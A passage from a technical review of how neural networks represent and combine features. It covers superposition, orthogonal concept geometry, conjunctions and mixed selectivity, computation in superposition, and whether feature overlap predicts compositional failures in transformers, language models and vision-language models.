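Under this bound, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 freely combining concepts, whereas random directions let the same layer hold a million features with ten active at once. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts concepts and the second counts features. The ten concepts above are 200 features, of which exactly ten are active in any image, so *c* corresponds to *k*, the number of active features. In both settings, the necessary width depends mainly on how many features are active at once and much less on how many there are in total.

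Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, study a problem that links the two: how many dimensions are enough for a threshold on weighted sums to pick out any chosen group of *k* items from a collection. The answer is 2*k* + 1, however large the collection. For groups of ten that is 21 dimensions, close to the 2*c* that binary cross-entropy needed.

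But the margin, meaning the gap between the readings and the threshold, can be very small. For ten items out of 200, the construction they analyse guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ for vectors of length 1. The best possible margin is about 0.16. For *k* items out of *m*, a margin of that order takes on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, as in compressed sensing. The margin also matters for composition. They prove that a code that can pick out every group of *k* items with margin μ can also pick out every group of up to *k* + 2μ*k* items. At the best margin, a code built for groups of ten therefore also handles groups of 13, while at 4 × 10⁻⁵³ the result doesn't extend to any larger groups.

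The rest of the gap comes from the assumptions. Free combination requires the readouts to work on every mixture, including the one in which all *c* yes-or-no concepts are present. The sparse bounds exclude such mixtures. If a million yes-or-no features could occur in any mixture, linear readouts would need a million dimensions. Garg and colleagues also choose each probe freely, which lets feature vectors overlap. In the theorem, gradient descent fits the probes to whichever combinations it is given, and requiring the probes to agree whichever combinations are used forces the feature vectors to be orthogonal.

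Composition saves an enormous amount of storage within a set of concepts, but the layer's width limits how many concepts can vary independently at once.

### What vision models have learned

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely three existing families of image encoders match this geometry. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The main datasets cover nearly every combination of their concepts. dSprites has simple drawn shapes that vary in six ways, MPI3D has images of real objects that vary in seven, and PUG-Animal has computer-generated animals that vary in species, background, size and texture.

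They found the part vector for "red" by averaging the vectors of all red images, a method from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* by Trager, Perera and colleagues. They then added up the parts for each image and calculated how much of the variance these sums explained. They counted only directions that the probes used, and rescaled them so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate the score.

The sums explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for untrained networks. Every trained model beat its baseline, but none came near 1. Scores in this range are also hard to interpret. In one illustration, a made-up code with no information about one of its two concepts still scored 0.56 after rescaling. In others, codes that allowed perfect classification scored as low as 0.32.

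To test orthogonality, they calculated the absolute cosines between part directions. These averaged 0.53 to 0.55 for two values of the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 for values of different concepts. The theorem predicts a cosine of zero between concepts and doesn't restrict it within a concept. Low cosines are common in wide layers, since random directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0.035. An untrained network is a more informative comparison. It averaged 0.32 between concepts, so training appears to bring the directions of different concepts closer to orthogonal.

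Many concepts also took up few dimensions. One direction captured nearly all the variation among the six sizes in dSprites, and four captured the ten vertical positions in MPI3D. This is only weak evidence that a crowded layer puts each concept's values close to a line, because size and position are continuous quantities, which a network might put on a line or curve even with plenty of room. Categories such as animal species took up more dimensions.

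To relate geometry to performance, the researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another 10%. Models that fitted the sum more closely were also more accurate on the new combinations. The correlation held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where most models were nearly perfect.

These combinations were new to the probes but not necessarily to the encoders, which had trained on huge image collections. A further test partly addresses this with ImageNet-AO, a set of images released after the CLIP models that show unusual adjective-noun pairs. This test used the models' own text vectors as readouts instead of trained probes. Models with a closer fit again did better. The evidence is still correlational, and a generally better encoder might improve both the fit and the accuracy without one causing the other.

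### How far the theorem reaches

The proof relies heavily on stability, the requirement that every permitted training set give identical readouts. In the example with *s* = 0.5, the colour and shape directions have a cosine of 0.24, so they are not orthogonal. Yet the readouts for both colour and shape classify the missing combination correctly, whichever of the four it is. This would still be true if any of the points moved slightly, so the code doesn't have to be an exact sum either. The theorem shows that stability and correct answers on new combinations together require this geometry. If compositional generalization means only correct answers, the theorem doesn't show that it requires this geometry.

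Orthogonality becomes more important as concepts are added. With two concepts whose differences have equal length, any cosine between −½ and ½ gives correct answers. With ten concepts, small overlaps with the other nine can all shift a reading in the same direction, and a readout trained on an anchor and its ten neighbours can fail once the cosines exceed 1/18, or about 0.06. For the main datasets, which have four to seven concepts, the same worst-case calculation gives limits from 0.17 for four concepts down to 0.08 for seven. The measured averages of 0.09 to 0.12 are in that range, though real overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel.

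A weaker form of stability might therefore be sufficient and more realistic. Giving up worst-case guarantees also eased the requirements for sparse features in Vompa's analysis. Uselis and colleagues leave average-case and approximate stability to future work.

The theorem also treats the encoder as fixed and retrains only the readout. In practice, the encoder is trained once, on one dataset, and an encoder that was never trained on a red circle could put the red circle's vector anywhere. The theorem specifies where the vector should go but doesn't explain how training would put it there. *Beyond Decodability* (Uselis, 2025) reports that networks trained from scratch often represented concepts that a linear readout could recover, but lacked the additive structure and so failed on new combinations. The structure appeared only when the training data were diverse.

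Most classifiers satisfy the theorem's restriction to linear readouts, because they end in a linear layer and everything before that layer counts as the encoder. The theorem therefore constrains only the last layer's input, and earlier layers may pack their features in any way that later ones can undo.

A linear readout also limits which tasks the code supports. It can decode the colour or the shape, but it can't detect "a red square or a blue circle" from an exact sum, for the same reason it couldn't learn an exception among Smolensky's two-letter strings. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse such limits with kernel theory, which describes what linear readouts can learn from a fixed code. They find that even a compositional code supports generalization only on tasks whose answer is a sum of contributions from parts and conjunctions.

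The theory doesn't cover relations or binding. Uselis and colleagues open their paper with a model trained on images of cats on people but never of a person on a cat. Their requirements ensure that it recognises the person and the cat in the new picture, but not that it can tell which is on top, since both pictures contain the same concepts. Scenes with two objects also raise the binding problem of which colour goes with which shape. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained about 500 small models on two-object scenes and tried to predict each scene's vector from its concepts. Sums of concept vectors recovered which colours and shapes were present, but not which colour belonged to which shape. Adding products of concept vectors, as in the binding schemes of the 1990s, recovered these pairings too, even for combinations missing from training.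 The models that generalized best to new objects were also those whose vectors were best fitted by a formula with products.

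## Reading and computing conjunctions of features

If a code sums one vector per part, a linear readout cannot pick out some groups of combinations, such as "red square or blue circle". Suppose a layer has one dimension for colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and one for shape (1 for square, 0 for circle). A linear readout's scores for the red square (1, 1) and the blue circle (0, 0) always add up to the same total as its scores for the red circle (1, 0) and the blue square (0, 1), as with Smolensky's two-letter strings, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, because the readout has to detect objects that are red or circular but not both.

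Adding a conjunction feature, which is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else, makes the task possible. The weighted sum

1 − colour − shape + 2 × conjunction

equals 1 for the red square and the blue circle, and 0 for the other two.

The number of possible conjunctions grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes need 10 part features, one on-off feature each, but they form 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations. A linear readout of the part and pair features can compute any function that is a sum of contributions from single attributes and pairs. An arbitrary function of all ten attributes needs a separate weight for each of the 1,024 combinations.

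Larger conjunctions also help less with new combinations. Any two attributes are present together in 256 of the 1,024 combinations, so a training set that omits some combinations still trains the readout on that pair. Only one combination can train the readout on a feature for a full combination. A network can store conjunctions alongside the individual attributes, or it can store only the attributes and compute conjunctions from them in a later layer.

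### Mixed selectivity and abstraction in the brain

Neuroscientists have found codes of the first kind in monkeys. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. Only nonlinear mixed selectivity helps with XOR. A neuron whose response to a red square is the sum of its responses to red and to squares adds nothing that a linear readout couldn't already compute. If the neuron responds more or less strongly than that sum, its selectivity is nonlinear and it carries some information about the conjunction. Rigotti and colleagues argued that such neurons greatly increase the number of functions a linear readout can compute.

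It is less clear how common these neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, asked whether a code can carry conjunctions and still support generalization. They used two measures:

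- **Shattering dimensionality** is the average accuracy of linear readouts over all the ways of splitting the experimental conditions into two equal groups.
- **Cross-condition generalization performance** is the accuracy of a readout trained on some conditions and tested on others. If it is above chance, they call the variable "abstract".

If the four coloured shapes lie at the corners of a square, colour and shape are both abstract, but XOR is unreadable. If the four points lie in random directions in a wide layer, every grouping is readable, but a readout trained on some of the points does not transfer to the others. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a distorted square can make XOR readable and still allow transfer. If the square has sides of length 2, lifting the points for the red square and the blue circle off the plane by a height *h* makes XOR readable. A max-margin colour readout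 trained only on the two squares still classifies both circles correctly as long as *h* is below 2. Without noise, the conjunctive signal can therefore be almost as strong as the colour signal before transfer fails.

In one experiment, two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either hold or release a button. The correct response to each image, and whether it earned a reward, depended on a context that switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. One split corresponds to context, one to reward and one to the correct action. If the eight conditions lay exactly at the corners of a box, with one dimension per variable, a linear readout could perfectly separate the two groups in only seven of the 35 splits.

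The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before an image appeared, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75, where chance is 0.5, and context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas. After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88, and reward and action were abstract in all three areas. To check whether an exact box could explain these results, the researchers simulated 100 noisy boxes per area with the same transfer performance as the real neurons. Every simulated box had a lower shattering dimensionality than the real neurons.

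A variable could also be readable without being abstract. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout trained on all conditions identified the context about 90% of the time after the image appeared, but a readout trained on only some of the conditions performed at chance on the rest.

The link to behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made errors, transfer performance for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much as transfer in the two prefrontal areas, but its estimates were about three times as noisy and the drop was not significant. The data therefore don't show that errors affect transfer more than decoding. The monkeys had also practised all eight conditions, so the conditions used to test transfer were new only to the readout.

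Ordinary training can produce the same geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was above 4. Linear readouts of the second layer could then recover all 35 splits of the digits with high accuracy, giving a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only the two trained splits were abstract.

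A brain can also separate the two kinds of code in time. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal activity first represented each number in conjunction with details such as its order. It then changed to a low-dimensional code for the decision, and this code generalized to new number pairs.

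### How stored conjunctions let a readout memorize

These measures show whether a good readout exists, but training may not find it. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studied what a readout learns when parts and conjunctions are both available. Its theory covers kernel models, which have a fixed code and a trained linear readout. Very wide networks behave like kernel models because training barely changes their internal features. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

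Their main theorem is that the output for any input is a sum of values, one for each part or conjunction of parts that occurred in training. For inputs with two parts, the output during training is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term lets the model fit any training set, including XOR. For a new pair, the readout has not learned a weight for that conjunction, so the last term is zero and the output is only a sum over parts. Adding conjunctions to the code therefore lets the model memorize exceptions but not predict new ones.

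Lippl and Stachenfeld apply the theorem to three tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Can a kernel model generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic addition | Add the hidden values of two items | Yes |
| Context dependence | Use a context to decide which of two features determines the answer | Yes, if each context has occurred with each feature value |
| Transitive equivalence | Infer that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C | No |

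Transitive equivalence fails for the same reason as XOR. Suppose A and C belong to one class, D and F belong to another, and the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new. The outputs for AC and DF should be high and those for AF and DC low, but a sum over parts makes the total output for AC and DF equal to the total for AF and DC. Context dependence works because the answer is a sum of two conjunctions, each combining the context with one feature, and all such conjunctions in the new inputs occurred in training.

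Even when the right solution exists, training may miss it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens.

A **memorization leak** occurs when the readout assigns to conjunctions some of the value that belongs to their parts. Suppose a model learns symbolic addition from sums that include zero, such as 3 + 0 and 0 + 4. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads the value over every feature that helps predict it. If the code represents each part twice as strongly as the conjunction, two thirds of the value of 3 goes to "3 in first position" and one third to the pair "3 and 0". The pairs learned in training are absent from 3 + 4, so the model outputs 4⅔ instead of 7.

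In general, the model multiplies the right answer by

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here *p* is the number of items that appear in training with every other item, and *S* is the share of the code's strength that belongs to each part. In the example, *p* is 1 and *S* is 0.4, which gives a factor of 0.67. Raising *p* to 3 increases the factor to 0.86, and it reaches 1 if the code has no conjunctions. In random ReLU networks, adding layers makes the leak worse because the conjunction of all the parts comes to dominate the code.

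A **shortcut bias** occurs when a single part predicts most of the training answers. In the hardest version of context dependence, training leaves out every input in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, always answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is right two thirds of the time. Some models learn this rule and memorize the exceptions as full conjunctions. These models scored 0% on the withheld inputs, where the rule is always wrong, while models with stronger codes for pairs scored 100%.

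Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested networks that learn their own features. They trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers on photographs. On new sums, the networks' answers were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. Placing two digits further apart reduced the conjunctive coding in the convolutional networks and brought their answers closer to correct. Training on more combinations also helped. All the architectures did worse than chance on the hardest version of context dependence and better than chance on the easier versions.

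The theorem's limit doesn't apply to all neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that networks whose features change substantially during training can generalize on transitive equivalence, because they tend to learn low-dimensional representations. If a network represents A, B and C with nearly the same internal vector, a rule it learns for A and B also applies to A and C.

### Computing every pair with shared neurons

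A layer could compute conjunctions of features by using one neuron per pair. For on-off features x₁ and x₂, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. Covering every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how to compute conjunctions of pairs of features with far fewer neurons than one per pair when only a few features are active at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. A readout tests whether "red" and "circle" are both active by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

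Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each reads any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then read both "red" and "circle". If both features are active, all 25 fire and their average output is at least 1. If red is active with two unrelated features, each of the 25 fires only if it also reads one of those two, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of ½ usually separates the two cases. The same 10,000 neurons are used for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features. This is computation in superposition, meaning that a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

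Hänni and colleagues prove that when each feature has its own input dimension and the number of active features *k* is fixed, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log *m*. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Their headline figure of about *m* to the power ⅔ is for deep networks, which also have to correct errors between layers.

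These results describe growth rates and don't indicate the size of real layers. In the simplest case, log *m* is raised to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

Computing conjunctions on demand saves space but doesn't by itself solve the generalization problem. Hänni and colleagues choose the readout for each pair by looking at the weights. A readout trained on data without red circles would have no examples of that pair for learning which neurons to average. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide random layer makes every pair readable. With a trained readout, such a layer is a kernel model of the kind Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, so it can memorize conjunctions without generalizing to new ones.

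### Errors between layers and the limit on computing

When features have overlapping directions, reading one gives, say, 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0. Computing conjunctions from these values can make the errors larger. Each layer of a deep network receives the errors of the one before it, so they could grow exponentially over many layers.

Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer that computes conjunctions. Correction relies on the features being on or off. For example, two ReLUs can compute

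ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 1½)

which turns any value up to ¼ into 0 and any value from ¾ upwards into 1. A network with fewer neurons than features can't do this for each feature separately. Shi and colleagues explain that the correction layer instead uses a random code with weights of −1, 0 and +1. Without errors, such a weighted sum of on-off features is a whole number, so rounding it removes small errors for many features at once.

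With this correction, a network of width about *m* to the power ⅔ can run a logical circuit *m* features wide through many layers, for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep few features active at every step. The correction also has to start before the errors get large. Hänni and colleagues show that if two features are separable only by a tiny margin, there may be no layer that makes their conjunction linearly readable.

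In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit prove a lower limit on the size of a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of *m* conjunctions. A list of *m* items has *m*! possible orders, so specifying one takes about *m* log *m* bits. A layer of width *d* has *d*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, *d* must be at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*). For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with one bit per weight could specify the order of at most about 900,000 conjunctions.

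A layer can represent exponentially many sparse features, but the number of freely chosen functions it can compute grows only about as fast as its number of weights. This limit doesn't apply when the network computes every pair, as in the work of Hänni and colleagues, because it doesn't have to store which pairs were chosen.

### What training finds

Gradient descent may not find such solutions, and the best-known example in which it seemed to turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083 per feature. The trained network's error was about 0.06, which suggested that it was computing in superposition.

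Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the set-up. The network received its inputs through random directions that overlapped slightly, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried this overlap to the output. They show that this is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

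where the matrix M mixes a little of every input into the other outputs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even for a network that had first trained with the mixing. For small amounts of mixing, more mixing gave a bigger advantage. The neurons' weights also lined up with the 50 strongest directions of M. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully reconstruct what the network does, hence the "probably" in their title, but the zero-mixing test is strong evidence that the network gained its advantage from the mixing.

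A small change to the training made superposition appear after all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the same kind of network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either drop one of two features, with errors of 1 and 0, or share neurons between them, with errors of 0.8 each. Dropping one gives a lower total squared error (1 versus 1.28), but sharing gives a lower total fourth-power error (0.82 versus 1).

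With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With every exponent tested above 2, it computed all of them about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. Ignoring half the features gave a fourth-power loss 28 times that of the trained network. The shared solution isn't exact, and its outputs averaged about 81% of the correct size.

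*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a similar contrast across 400 small networks. Networks trained with squared error had at least one feature that no linear rule could read, even when only one feature was active. In networks 400 units wide trained with the fourth power of the error, this happened only when more than ten features were active.

Training on conjunctions can lead to a different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the conjunction of every pair of 100 on-off inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active. The networks learned a dense code, in which every neuron reads every input with either a positive or a negative weight. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons that give both inputs the same sign and subtracts the activations of those that give them opposite signs. After scaling, the total is 1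 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, apart from interference from other inputs.

When ten or more inputs were active, networks tended not to learn conjunctions, especially if they had few neurons. Some instead learned to add about 0.4 to the output for each active member of a pair. Sparsity therefore affects whether a network learns to compute conjunctions at all, as well as how accurately it computes them. Newgas drew the active inputs at random and didn't withhold any pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned circuit extends to a new pair.

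For language models, the evidence is indirect. If these models compute in superposition, they should correct errors, and so respond more strongly to changes along feature directions than along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They found candidate feature directions by comparing prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", pushed the activations in an early layer along them, and measured the change near the last layer. Small pushes had little effect, as expected if the models correct errors. Pushes along an even mixture of two candidate directions had to be larger than pushes along either direction alone to have a similar effect, while random directions showed no such difference.

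The effect is small. The fitted exponent is about 2.3, where 2 would mean no preference, which implies that a mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. In such a mixture, each feature has about 71% of the strength it would have if the whole push were along its own direction. Correction that suppresses weak signals could therefore also suppress two real features that are weakly present together.

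## Whether overlap between features predicts failures to combine them

A layer can pack features along overlapping directions, and an ideal decoder could still recover every sparse combination of them exactly if there were no noise. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that real networks have noise and imperfect decoders, so recovery is lossy and a network confuses features that are active together if their directions are similar. If so, researchers should be able to use the angles between feature directions to predict which combinations a model will get wrong, before testing the model on them.

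Moderate overlap may not do much harm. As with overlapping roles in a tensor product, an exact readout of two features amplifies noise by at most 25% when their directions have a cosine of 0.6, and by only 2% when it is 0.2. Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a decoder whose probes are all slightly wrong. Part of this bound grows as the active directions align, but for two features it grows by a factor of at most √2. The hypothesis therefore requires very large overlaps, many overlapping features at once, or a decoder that is far from ideal.

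### The interference score

Lu and colleagues measure overlap with a score they call compositional interference. For a combination that involves *k* feature directions, it is

CI = maxᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

One sums each direction's absolute cosines with all the others, then divides the largest sum by *k*.

Suppose "jump" has the direction (1, 0), "left" has (0, 1) and "twice" has (0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 0 for jump and left, 0.8 for jump and twice, and 0.6 for left and twice. Adding each feature's cosines with the other two gives 0.8 for jump, 0.6 for left and 1.4 for twice. The score for "jump left twice" is the largest total divided by the number of features, 1.4/3, or about 0.47. Three directions at right angles would score 0, and three identical ones would score ⅔. Exactly opposite directions count as complete overlap because they cancel when both features are active.

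### Small transformers on SCAN

Lu and colleagues first tried the score on SCAN, the task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained ten-layer transformers of four widths on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The number of training examples was always 100,000, so a model with lower coverage saw fewer commands more often. This table gives the percentage of held-out commands that each model got entirely right:

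| Share of commands in training | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9 | 70.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 8% | 46.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| 16% | 76.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| 32% | 95.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| 80% | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Coverage helped at every width, but width made a large difference only between 8 and 12. SCAN has 13 words, so a layer of width 12 has nearly one dimension per word, and only the width-8 model had far fewer dimensions than words. Even that model may have lost accuracy for reasons other than overlap, since a narrower model also has fewer weights and this one divided its eight dimensions among four attention heads. It still reached 95% accuracy when trained on 32% of the commands, so seeing more combinations largely made up for the lack of width.

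The geometry also changed with coverage. In the 64-wide model trained on 8% of the commands, words with similar functions clustered together, with verbs in one group and modifiers in another. In the model trained on 80%, the words' directions were much closer to orthogonal. Both models had more than enough dimensions for 13 orthogonal directions, so the overlap in the first model came from its training data rather than a lack of space. A link between overlap and failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that limited storage is linked to failure.

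Within a single model, commands with higher scores failed more often. The strongest correlation between score and correctness was −0.28, for the 12-wide model with 4% coverage, which failed on 30% of commands. When Lu and colleagues ranked that model's commands from highest to lowest score, the average precision was 46%, compared with 30% for a random order. Average precision is the share of failures among the commands ranked so far, averaged over the points where each failure appears. In models that got nearly everything right, the correlation was close to zero and occasionally positive.

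Command length is a confound because longer commands are harder, and dividing by *k* doesn't make their scores fully comparable with those of shorter ones. If every cosine is 0.3, for example, two directions score 0.15 and six score 0.25. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing only commands with the same number of concepts. The pattern mostly held, but it was weaker for commands with two concepts, where many errors were of another kind, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

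They also checked whether the score merely reflects how often words occur in training, alone or together. The score correlated more strongly with correctness than either count did in 11 of 13 settings.

The most informative control used 75 models of width 32, all trained on the same commands and differing only in their random seed. If overlap in a particular model causes that model's failures, its own scores should predict them better than another model's scores do. The advantage was small. A model's own ranking predicted its failures better than about 56% of the rankings from other models, where chance is 50% (p = 0.008). Most of what the score predicts is therefore common to all models trained on these data, and could come from the commands themselves or from how well the training set prepares a model for them.

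Another doubt comes from how Lu and colleagues estimate directions. They represent "twice" by averaging the activations at that word over many commands. The model has read a verb by then, and attention may have mixed some information about the verb into those activations. A high cosine between "jump" and "twice" could therefore arise partly because the model has begun to combine them, rather than because it stores them along similar directions.

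### Two-hop questions and facts in other languages

The tests on language models start with two-hop questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Each combines two simple questions, in this case who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. Most of the dataset comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025). Lu and colleagues took the activations at the end of each simple question, subtracted the average for similar questions, and computed the score from the two resulting vectors.

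They counted only items for which the model answered both simple questions correctly. A model that doesn't know when Orwell was born will usually miss the combined question whatever the geometry of its features, so that failure wouldn't show that it can't combine facts. Even with this filter, the models failed on most of the combined questions.

| Model | Failure rate | Average precision when ranked by score | Correlation with correctness, single questions | Correlation with accuracy, questions in bins |
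|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 87% | −0.210 | −0.855 |
| OLMo-7B | 79% | 84% | −0.146 | −0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 70% | −0.207 | −0.914 |

The last column looks much stronger than the one before it because it compares bins of questions, and averaging within a bin removes the differences that the score doesn't explain. Across individual questions, the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in Llama's correctness.

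The result for Llama also depends on subtracting the averages. Without that step, the correlation is +0.178, which has the opposite sign from the prediction. Lu and colleagues explain that types of question differ in typical overlap and in difficulty, which hides the relationship when all types are pooled. Within each type, higher scores still went with more failures. They chose the groups for Llama by looking at plots of its activations, which leaves some room for choice, but an automatic clustering method gave similar results for the other two models.

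In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy did not rise steadily across roughly the tenth of questions with the highest scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that overlap between closely related concepts may sometimes help, as it did when "December" strengthened the reading for "Christmas" in the Wikipedia experiment.

Khandelwal and Pavlick could sometimes detect the intermediate answer, such as George Orwell, inside the model, but in other cases the model seemed to go straight to the final answer. In those cases, the angle between the two simple questions may measure nothing that the model uses. The failures may also have a different cause. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which models retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but their later layers often did not use it. That would be a fault in the order of processing, and it could occur even with orthogonal features.

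The other test, by Lu and colleagues, measures recall of facts in ten languages. They treat a Spanish question about the capital of Spain as a combination of a fact and a language. They represent the fact by the activations for the English version of the question, and the language by a set of directions that capture most of the variation in Spanish text. In all ten languages, Llama-3.2-3B tended to have more trouble recalling facts that overlapped more with the language. The correlation between overlap and recall ranged from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

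For Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, ranking by the score found failures better than a random order in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, where average precision was 22.6%, slightly below the failure rate of 23.7%. Qwen's training data include a lot of Chinese, so Lu and colleagues suggest that it may recall some facts directly in Chinese without using an English-centred representation. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and have not tested it.

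None of these language-model tests rules out the influence of training data. A famous author's birth year may appear in many documents next to the book's title, so the combined question isn't new to the model. An obscure author may have both an unusual activation vector and few such documents. Lu and colleagues made the comparison with word counts only for SCAN, because the training data of language models are usually secret or too large to count. OLMo's training data are public, so the comparison would be laborious but possible for that model. The tested models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might decode overlapping features better.

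### Confusions between objects in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar correlation. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) estimated a vector for each coloured shape from images of single objects. They then asked three models whether an image of 2 to 40 coloured shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. The more similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar other shape in the image, the more the models tended to miss a target that was present or report one that was absent. Binned correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present, and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

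But two shapes have similar vectors exactly when they share a colour or a form. Almost any theory, including one in which the model loses track of which colour goes with which shape, predicts that a purple star and a blue heart will make a purple heart hard to find. Images with more shapes are also more likely to contain a close match.

A task with colours alone separates geometry from appearance somewhat better. The models had to pick the labelled square whose colour was closest to a target. Their confidence correlated more strongly with similarity between their own colour vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with similarity on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). But both measures predicted the chosen answer about equally well, so the vectors were better only at explaining confidence, not errors.

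Savietto and colleagues did intervene on the vectors. When they replaced the component for one colour with the component for another, the models reported the new colour in photographs 85% to 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the models use these directions, but they never varied the overlap between the directions.

In an earlier study, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined shared neurons in the image-and-caption model CLIP. They used 500 images of simple shapes and the 1,000 neurons that responded most selectively to a few features. Pairs of features that scored higher on neuron sharing lay closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. The researchers call the correlation weak and give no coefficient.

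A more basic problem is that the study's sharing score adds the two features' shares of each neuron's response. Ten neurons for red and ten others for square therefore score the same as twenty neurons that respond equally to both. The score measures how many neurons favour either feature, so it can't show whether the same neurons respond to both. I would give this study little weight.

### Changing the representation during training

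Correlations can't show whether overlap causes the failures, so experiments that alter a network's representations are more valuable. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du penalized departures from compositional structure. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation, so combining two inputs and then mapping the result is the same as mapping each input and then combining them. Their homomorphism error measures how far a network falls short of this. A small auxiliary network predicts, for example, the vector for "jump twice" from the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors.

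They trained four-layer transformers, 128 units wide, on a language like SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands to disrupt learning. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, accuracy on test commands fell from about 47% to 42%, while the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages for each number of inserted words explained 73% of the variance in accuracy.

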